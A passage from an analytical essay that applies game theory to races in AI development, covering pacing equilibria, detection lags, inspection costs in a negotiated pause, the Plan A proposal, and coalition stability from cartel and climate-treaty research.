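However, the only losses included in that conclusion are the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. The conclusion also assumes that racing makes both firms richer. If α is barely larger than β, so that nearly all of one firm's gain comes from the other's loss, the lower cutoff is close to zero and even a small hazard can sustain pacing. The ten groups were in that position, and a group that expected the other nine to follow it would not have defected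 even at 0.2% a year.

### Why a leader might wait

Between the cutoffs, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects to happen after it slows down. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that has just reached the threshold, with a rival 0.1 units of capability behind. If the leader paces and the follower races, the follower catches up in two years. The wait adds no danger because the follower is still below the threshold.

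Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader for each unit of its current profit. Pacing until the follower catches up is worth 0.340 if both then race, and the leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety. If both then pace, waiting is worth 0.370 by the same formulas. The leader therefore does better by letting the follower catch up if both will pace afterwards.

The firms have to pause before they are too far past the threshold. For two evenly matched firms facing a constant hazard of 9% a year, pausing until safety catches up is better than racing forever only if the pause lasts less than about 15 months. If it lasts longer, the lost profits and the danger during the pause outweigh the safety at the end of it.

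### The threat to race, and the time it takes to notice cheating

Pacing can also rest on an explicit threat. Both firms pace for as long as both have always done so, and if either departs from this, both race forever. Game theorists call such a rule a grim trigger. The threat is credible up to the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best answer to a rival that races. When no possible hazard exceeds that cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent pacing can last if and only if each firm prefers it to permanent racing. (Cooperation between firms need not be cautious, though. In some cases they would earn even more by taking turns to run past the threshold.)

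A coalition that has renounced force can still make this threat, but carrying it out would expose everyone to the disaster it was meant to prevent. In the scenario in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a race carries an 80% risk, and a leader would rather keep waiting than answer a rival's breakout, so the rival has no reason to believe the threat, however good the monitoring is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms don't need the threat when the danger is this high, because above the upper cutoff racing isn't worthwhile even if the rival never responds.

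Below that cutoff, the threat works only if firms notice cheating soon enough. AI companies have internal models that outsiders cannot see, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only deployed models. A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which grows with the lag. Its rival then races too, but never closes the gap.

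With the numbers above and a constant hazard beyond the threshold, their formula gives these limits:

| Yearly hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

If every rate were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long, and 0.9 years would become about a month. The pattern matters more than the particular numbers. The less dangerous the technology, the sooner rivals must discover a breach, and below the lower cutoff even instant discovery does not help.

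Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company and report on its internal progress. Their calculation assumes that a model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. If a hidden model could cause the disaster before deployment, racing in secret would be riskier for the firm doing it, but the others would also be in danger before they knew the model existed.

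### A rival that might never stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that visible stops can solve the problem even if a firm that stops developing can never start again, which seems a much bigger gamble than pacing. Once the danger is high enough that neither firm would want to continue alone, either can stop first, knowing that the other will see it and stop too.

Fear of a shared disaster can fail to hold rivals back if news that one has stopped travels too slowly, or if the other might be a firm that never stops. In one example, each year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster, the firms discount the future at 10% a year, and news of a stop takes two years to arrive on average. If each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop, they race until disaster strikes. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race forever. Above 17%, the higher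 that chance is, the less likely two willing firms are to race forever.

The firms need so little trust because the danger is so great. If the chance of disaster is 45% a year, then by the same formulas they need about 38% trust before endless racing stops being an equilibrium.

Faster news that a rival has stopped doesn't always help firms stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the news takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive, the firms may be able to stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep going until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, a firm can risk stopping first because a willing rival will soon follow.

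### Rival states

Researchers have built simpler models of competition between states. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They reasoned that the assumptions that make winning so attractive also make the race extremely dangerous.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show when one game turns into the other. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to risk. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of coming first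 is x, which is below one half.

A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24, and each country can expect 60 when both are careful. With c at 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 74, so it accelerates. With c at 40, it gets 44, so it stays careful as long as it expects its rival to do the same.

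Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. If the countries use a grim trigger and earn the same in the meantime at either pace, their condition for restraint becomes:

c > (chance that AGI arrives this round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B)

When that chance is 10%, the cost only has to exceed 2.4 instead of 24, because a country that cheats will probably have to live through the race it started before anyone wins. As AGI gets closer, the required cost rises back towards 24, so restraint is easiest to sustain early, when the prize seems distant. This calculation assumes that each country learns after a single round what the other did.

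Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to be ahead. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and put safety first. One of them eventually wins even if both pause. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would be ruinous for both. They find four possible "worlds":

- In *Preemption*, both states race.
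- In *Trust*, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, so they are in a stag hunt.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause.
- In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Which world the states are in depends largely on how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning safely would be. Suppose the states are level, the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the states then race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. They are in the Trust world if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, and they both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad.

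If the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, the laggard can raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the frontrunner pauses. When a loss of control is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the laggard races and the frontrunner still prefers to pause. In this range, called Subversion, fear restrains only the state that was already likely to win. Above 3.6 times, both states pause. A clear lead therefore makes a mutual pause certain at a much lower level of fear than the 8.9 times that evenly matched states need.

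A smaller risk has less effect in this model than in Fudenberg and Koh's. If racing carried a 2% risk instead of 15%, two evenly matched states would need to think a loss of control 4.4 times as bad as winning is good before a mutual pause became certain, compared with 8.9 times at 15%. This is because a state in this model gains speed by giving up safety, so a small risk brings only a small head start, and small risks are hardest to restrain when they bring large advantages.

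*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler rule for that case. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A country that builds it alone either wins or causes a catastrophe ("doom"). The race becomes a stag hunt when the probability of doom exceeds W ÷ (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10% is enough. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A total risk of 0.2% would be enough only if doom were more than 499 times as bad.

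### Why the danger restrains rivals here and cancels in Tan's game

These results seem to contradict Tan, in whose game the loss from a disaster cancels out. The two analyses differ mainly in what the rival does if a player holds back. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the rival holds back too, so the player's restraint prevents the disaster.

The same cancellation occurs in the more hopeful models. In Abraham and colleagues' game, once one country has accelerated, the other bears the cost c whether it accelerates or not, so c does not affect its choice. Something similar happens to Fudenberg and Koh's firms if they start level and cannot see each other's latest work. If one firm is going to race regardless, the other cannot lower the danger by slowing down, so both racing is a Nash equilibrium at any level of hazard.

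In Tan's example, going first was worth −65, and holding back was worth −100 because the rival then deployed. If the rival might hold back too, in which case both get 0, a player does better to wait when it thinks the chance of this is above 35%. Doubling the loss from a disaster lowers that threshold to 17.5%. So when the rival might hold back, a worse disaster makes waiting more attractive, which is the opposite of Tan's result. But if the system had a 99% chance of being safe, going first would be worth 29.5, and waiting would be worse even if the rival were certain to hold back, so small risks fail to restrain the players in this version too.

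The models also differ in timing. Tan's players make one irreversible decision, and the loser cannot respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep adjusting their speeds, so a firm that cheats gains only the lead it can build before others notice. Real rivals could start out able to adjust and end up facing one irreversible decision. The closer they come to a system that would settle the contest, the less a threat to respond later deters them. The rising cost requirement in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game also suggests this.

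### More than two rivals

Tan argues that the cancellation holds with any number of players. The hopeful result can hold too, at least in principle. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh explain that when stops are visible and permanent, each firm that stops knows the others will see it and stop in turn, down to a last firm that would not want to continue alone. But every firm has to be willing to stop and has to believe that the others are willing too. If nine rivals are each independently 90% likely to be willing, the chance that all nine are is only 39%.

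Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates what happens when each lab chooses once, without responding to the others, how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all of them, but each lab counts only its own share of the loss. A lab that arrives earlier also has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

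Gan measures the pressure to race by how much the total hazard would have to fall before a lab accepted one more month of delay. The numbers come from an illustrative scenario in which three labs racing at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Number of labs | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
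| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

For three labs, 7.5 of the 8.3 points come from competition for the prize, and only half a point comes from ignoring the other labs' losses. A lab that valued its rivals' survival as much as its own would still face pressure to race. If one lab slows down alone, the industry benefits much less than it would from a common rule. These figures hold the total danger fixed as labs join. If each new lab adds its own danger, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but Gan finds that the total risk still rises in every case from one lab to five.

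The threat to race is also clumsier in a larger group. If one of the ten groups defects at 0.2% a year and the other nine all defect in response, the punishment reduces each loyal member's value by about a quarter. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can ignore a rival that trails behind, because only the leader creates danger. That might be true of advanced AI, but not of dangerous pathogens, which can leak from even a backward laboratory.

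### Rivals who disagree about the danger

The models mostly assume that everyone agrees on the risk. If players disagree, the least worried one can start the race. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, so that the cutoff in the LessWrong post is 10%. A country that puts the risk at 5% will build regardless of what its rival does. A rival that puts it at 20% fears the disaster enough to keep to an agreement, but once it expects the first country to build, its best response is to build as well.

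A rival may race even harder if it thinks its own system is the safer one, which is how Tan's saviour premium arises. Leaders of AI companies seem to disagree about the risk. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero".

People can also agree on the size of the risk but disagree about whether it is worth taking. One commenter on the post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly might let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who believed this might accept a gamble that would look terrible for the country as a whole.

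Abraham and colleagues therefore make cooperation depend on a shared assessment of the danger and a way for each country to verify what the other is doing. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the government safety institutes that followed. These show concern, but they don't show that any government now fears losing control of AI more than losing the race. In July 2025 the White House published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

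## The view that restraint lasts while cheating can be seen and answered

Two governments that fear losing a race more than they fear AI might still hold back if each could check on the other. Under conditional restraint, each side holds back as long as the other does, and resumes its own programme if it finds the other cheating. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an AI safety pact could work this way without trust, because each side needs only enough confidence that the other faces the same limits. Conditional restraint also suits a coalition that has renounced war and central authority, because restarting one's own programme requires neither.

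As with a grim trigger, a cheat who is discovered loses the benefits of cooperation from then on, but here discovery is uncertain. Suppose undetected cheating is worth 0.7 more than cooperating, and detected cheating is worth 1.5 less. If q is the chance of detection, cheating is no better than cooperating when q × 1.5 is at least (1 − q) × 0.7, so q has to be at least about 32%.

Those figures come from *Agreements Have a Clock*, in which Gan asks how much inspection two countries would need during a pause in AI development, and whether they would pay for it. Rivals in Gan's model may never discover a breach, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's they always discover it after a fixed lag.

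### The time left to respond

Gan's example has a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both pause at the point where AI can automate AI engineering. Before the pause, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which is what it picks up from the leader's work. At first, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, so it slows down. It needs 12 months to close a six-month lead. Gan calls this the catch-up time. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed:

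catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. The ratio is 1 with no diffusion (u = 0) and 2 when diffusion supplies about 80% of the progress (u ≈ 3.9).

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan's main example assumes an instant restart, so the window is initially 12 months long.

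A leader could use those 12 months to pause alone. In Gan's scenario, that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80%, when both countries race, to 29%. A mutual pause can last longer, and lowers the chance to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. But these figures assume that the first country to complete development somehow ends the danger from the other's programme. If the follower's programme is also completed, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

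### What each country stands to gain

In the game itself, Gan uses lower risks to represent the danger as governments might perceive it. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. If both pause or both advance, each can expect half the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

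| What happens | Calculation | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret while its rival pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race openly | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. Inspections help only if a country would respond to a breakout it discovered. Here it would, because if it discovers the breakout in time, its payoff is 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from continuing to wait.

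### How much inspection is enough

Say that inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month. The chance that they uncover it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that advances in secret gets 1.0 if they do and 3.2 if they don't. It does at least as well by complying when:

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, so the average time to a discovery can be at most 31 months.

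There is also an upper limit, because each country has to pay for the inspections. Gan sets the cost to each at 27 × m. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than an open race, neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. At that rate inspectors would take 18 months on average to find a secret programme. The agreement is possible as long as the inspection needed for deterrence costs no more than the countries will pay. With these numbers, that requires a window of at least 6.89 months. (Even then, both countries racing remains an equilibrium, so the agreement can hold but nothing guarantees that it will.)

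At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a country from breaking out, but one that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The agreement makes the attempt unattractive rather than preventing it, so it might not deter a leader who cared more about winning than Gan assumes, or less about the danger. Reducing the chance of success to one in ten would take six times as much inspection, which is more than three times what either country would pay. Even if they paid the maximum, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time.

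### Why deterrence needs no bluff

In Gan's game the leader openly proposes a level of inspection, the follower accepts or refuses, and both know the odds. If the chance of detection is 32%, a potential cheat can work out that cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Above 32%, cheating is worth less than complying. The coalition can therefore deter cheating without deceiving anyone, by announcing the true odds and keeping only the times and places of inspections secret.

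A coalition could save by bluffing, funding inspections with a 10% chance of success, which cost each country about 0.24, while announcing inspections with a 32% chance, which cost 0.86. But if the other side found out, it would see that cheating was worth 2.98 and would have good reason to doubt the next announcement.

The leader must also be willing to carry out its threat to restart. In Gan's original scenario, where racing carries an 80% risk, the leader wouldn't restart at first, so only a bluff could deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat becomes credible. At the usual cost of inspection, the agreement can then hold until month 10.4.

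### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year as a result. A country that starts cheating later has just as much progress to make but more computing power to make it with.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Average time to a discovery needed to deter | Value of cooperating after paying for inspection |
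|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but paying for them would leave both countries with less than the 1.0 they would get from racing. The gap between the two countries' AI systems would not change.

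Gan's other cases show how much the date can move:

| Change to the main example | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It cannot begin |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
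| The leader would gain 60% of the control in an open race | Month 2.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more rewarding. In Gan's simulation, it reduces the risk from a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to break out and will give up more to prevent a breakout. Verifying the research adds to the cost of inspection, but the benefit remains unless that cost rises by more than 27%.

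The game stops applying at 31.8 because the 36-month pause then has too little time left for a cheater to catch up.

The more alike the rivals are, the less time they have to detect and answer cheating. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could cheat and catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much inspection. The two could not reach an agreement at the usual cost of inspection, but they could at half that cost. If the countries were equal in capability too, a cheat would be ahead at once, and the agreement would depend on how long a lead it needs to win. The agreement can't begin if a six-month lead is enough, but it can hold until month 12.4 if winning takes a 12-month lead.

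### What the dates depend on

The window shrinks because computing power grows, but the dates depend on numbers Gan chose. The values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence, and the risks, development costs and price of inspection are also illustrative. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that, throughout the pause, the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to become decisive. If that period also shrinks as chips accumulate, the agreement may end at month 12.4. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by a group of forecasters in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

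Perhaps the most important assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule at month 36, it still reaches the final level of AI first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The model is about situations where a temporary lead is itself valuable, for instance because a country can use it to coerce or disable its rival.

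A smaller danger makes the agreement harder to sustain. Suppose that racing carries a total risk of 2%, which is about what a yearly risk of 0.2% comes to over ten years, that one country advancing alone carries 1%, and that a mutual pause carries none. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, cooperating is worth 2.80, racing 2.14 and an undetected breakout 4.15. Deterrence then requires a 67% chance of timely detection instead of 32%. The gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 0.66, of which only 0.06 comes from avoiding catastrophe and the rest from money saved on development. For the agreement to begin at all, the countries would need a response window of about 46 months, or inspections at about a quarter of the price.

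Conditional restraint is hard to sustain when the danger is small as well as when it is very large. In Gan's milder version of the scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, the agreement lasted only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 when inspection cost half as much.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for conditional restraint in AI is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), which presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and keep developing AI at an agreed pace. They pause in 2035, when AI is at about the level of top human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make more powerful systems safe before restarting in 2040.

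*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a deal between two countries that has to work even if each expects the other to cheat as much as it can. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can audit. The planners expect to find 98.5% of the existing chips. Each country has its own regulators, who can compare their rules because most research is public, so the plan needs no single global regulator.

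Gan uses the model to test this plan, and a five-year pause looks difficult. In the main example, an agreement that began in January 2035 would stop being worthwhile in the summer of 2036. By the same equations, halving the cost of inspections would make it last about three years. Inspections would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes for the agreement to last until the scheduled restart was too close for cheating to be worthwhile. Gan's pause also begins at a less advanced stage than Plan A's. At the level where Plan A would stop, research in the model runs ten times as fast on the same chips, so the agreement would stop being worthwhile even sooner if the gap between the countries stayed the same.

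The planners estimate that a country training AI on the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, whereas Gan's follower needs a year to catch up. The two hidden programmes are similar in size, since Gan's follower does about as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would support. The estimates differ mainly because Gan's follower only has to pass the level where the leader stopped, with a lot of help from what the leader already knows, while the planners' cheat has to reach an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of progress in which AI improves itself. Which estimate is relevant depends on how much a country could do with a temporary lead.

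In Gan's account, the window for responding to cheating shrinks as the cheater's computing power grows. Plan A's control over chips might also slow this, because if every new chip goes to a monitored site, a hidden programme has only the chips it started with. But the planners would also publish most of their research, which would help China catch up with the United States, and rivals of equal ability have less time to respond to each other.

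*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or forces the others to abandon it, at around 20%. It puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. At a constant rate, that would be 6.7% a year, or 29% over a five-year pause. If the deal did break down, the chips accumulated in the meantime would make the new race faster and more dangerous.

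The planners' answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could defend them there, so if the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to keep the other from seizing them. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, also mentions kill switches that the rival would control. A coalition that has renounced force could probably accept a kill switch if everyone agreed beforehand. Putting the data centres within reach of the other side's army is harder to accept, because it works only if each side believes the other might attack.

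Critics doubt that negotiations between the two countries would even reach the question of inspections. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that verification doesn't settle who keeps the lead or how to divide the gains. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would make the deal attractive to China but probably unacceptable to Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Gan's model shows a similar problem. If the leader expected 60% of the control in an open race and the agreement preserved that split, the follower would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement could hold only until month 2.9.

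So far the U.S. and Chinese governments have agreed to talk. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the White House expected the two sides to meet by November.

### When inspection is itself a threat

Inspectors who can prove that a country is keeping an arms control agreement may also learn how to attack that country. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main reason countries seldom agree to limit their weapons.

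In their model, one country might arm and another might inspect it. Inspection has to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but limited enough that the inspecting country would rather keep the agreement than use what it learns to attack or outbuild the other. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected country can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a country was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect inspection, a country whose rival cheated would be no worse off than if there had been no deal, since it would know at once and could respond just as it would have then. Until one of them cheated, both would save the cost of an arms race.

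Gan is less optimistic about this because inspections at the start of the pause cost more than half of what each country gains by cooperating. Coe and Vaynman think inspectors usually cost almost nothing compared with weapons. But Gan leaves out the danger of exposure. Counting it would raise the real cost of inspection, and in Gan's example, doubling the cost is enough to rule out an agreement from the start.

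Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three arms races that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites were mostly Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that both hid weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was then trying to get Iraqis to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

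Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to protect it.

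AI has some of the features that Coe and Vaynman associate with easy inspection, since the largest data centres are enormous and few in number. But the same chips can serve a bank, a hospital or an army. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost any technology has both military and civilian uses, and that states want to restrain military competition without giving up the valuable civilian ones. Inspectors of an AI laboratory might also learn how to build its systems. In Gan's terms, that would speed up diffusion and so shorten the time left to respond. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists among the challenges for AI agreements the conflict between transparency and security and the difficulty of proving that something isn't happening, but concludes that verification may be workable.

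### Ways around the objection

Inspectors may not need to see everything. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own sites either. The later proposal gave inspectors access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both sides signed the treaty knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. This fits Gan's point that inspections can deter cheating even when they are far from certain to find it.

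Coe and Vaynman suggest leaving the inspections to a third party that reports only whether a country is complying. This would solve the problem if both sides trusted the third party to be honest and to keep out spies, but the CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. Better remote sensing would also help, since a country needn't let inspectors in if its rival can see enough from outside.

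Plan A's authors would make most of the secrets public instead. In their preferred version, companies publish their training code and algorithms but protect the trained models themselves. A rival's inspector then has less to steal, and so does a rival's spy. The trouble is that a covert project can use whatever the companies publish. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the author estimates the trade-off for this option and two more secretive ones:

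| What outsiders can see | Share of AI progress that covert projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Edited reports from auditors who work in isolation | 24% | 40% |
| An occasional yes-or-no signal | 7% | 0% |

These are one person's rough estimates, but they show why the choice is difficult. An occasional yes-or-no signal would protect secrets best but leave regulators and the public with almost nothing to base safety rules on.

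A coalition that has renounced force may find it easier to get inspectors admitted. Iraq's government had good reason to think inspections would help people who wanted to overthrow it, and it would have had less to fear from countries it believed would never attack. But the promise reassures an inspected country only if it is believed. Even then, a rival could use what its inspectors learned to build a better system. A coalition that depends on the threat to restart development can't promise never to do that.

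## The view that members must gain what outsiders are denied

Threatening to restart a dangerous programme is a clumsy way to hold a coalition together, because carrying out the threat endangers everyone. Economists who study treaties have instead looked for a benefit that only members get, because voluntary coalitions without one tend to be very small.

### Why coalitions stay small

The usual test of stability comes from research on cartels. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, considered an industry in which some firms restrict their output to raise the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. The outsiders earn more than the members. A member may still do better to stay, because leaving would lower the price it gets. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally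 stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a finite number of identical firms can always form a cartel that passes both tests, but it may be tiny. In their example, the only stable cartel has three firms, no matter how many more the industry has.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that treaties that hold together without outside enforcement achieve little when many countries share a resource.

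For example, ten states could each take a precaution that costs 1 and is worth 0.3 to every state, including the one that takes it. A state acting alone loses 0.7. Coalition members do whatever is best for them jointly. With k members, each precaution is worth 0.3 × k to the group, so they act once there are at least four of them.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|
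| Three | 0 (nobody acts) | 0 |
| Four | 0.2 | 0 |
| Five | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Ten | 2.0 | 2.7 |

A coalition of four is the only stable one that takes any action. An outsider gets 1.2 without contributing and would get 0.5 by joining, so it stays out. A coalition of three would attract a fourth member, and any coalition larger than four would lose members.

Four is also Schelling's k for this game, but here a member can't quit and free ride on the rest. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop taking precautions too, because continuing would leave them worse off, and that prospect keeps the fourth member in.

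A coalition of four gives the ten states a total of 8, out of a possible 20. Making the precaution more valuable doesn't help much. If it were worth 0.45 to each state, the stable coalition would shrink to three, although all ten acting would give each state 3.5. If it were worth only 0.15, seven states would join, but even full cooperation would give each just 0.5. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls it an "important yet depressing" general finding that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it.

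By the same test, the ten groups in the earlier example would form a coalition of three. The seven defectors would each add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, making it 1.4%, compared with 2% if all ten defected. The chance of a catastrophe within a century would be 76% instead of 87%.

States can often choose how much to do, as well as whether to act. Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, use a standard model in which each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. A member of a club of K countries cuts K times as much as a country acting alone. By their formulas, staying in the club instead of leaving is worth (K − 1)(3 − K) ÷ 2, in suitable units. That is positive for a club of two, zero for three and negative for anything larger. With ten countries, a club of three raises total cuts from 10 units to 16, when 100 would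 be best for the group. A larger club asks more of each member, which increases the temptation to leave. (The limit of three depends on the shape of the costs. If the cost of each further cut rises less and less steeply, much larger coalitions can be stable.)

### What a penalty changes

Now suppose outsiders face a penalty of 0.7. A member that leaves a coalition of five or more gains 1 by dropping its precaution but loses the 0.3 that the precaution brought it, so the penalty exactly cancels its net gain of 0.7. All ten states can stay in and get 2.0 each, and a penalty slightly above 0.7 makes staying strictly better. A benefit of 0.7 reserved for members would have the same effect.

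In practice, the penalty usually depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.1. An outsider facing four members loses 0.4 and still does better outside, but one facing eight loses 0.8 and does better to join. Coalitions of four and ten are then both stable. The states are in something like a stag hunt, and a coalition that starts small may never grow.

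### The climate club

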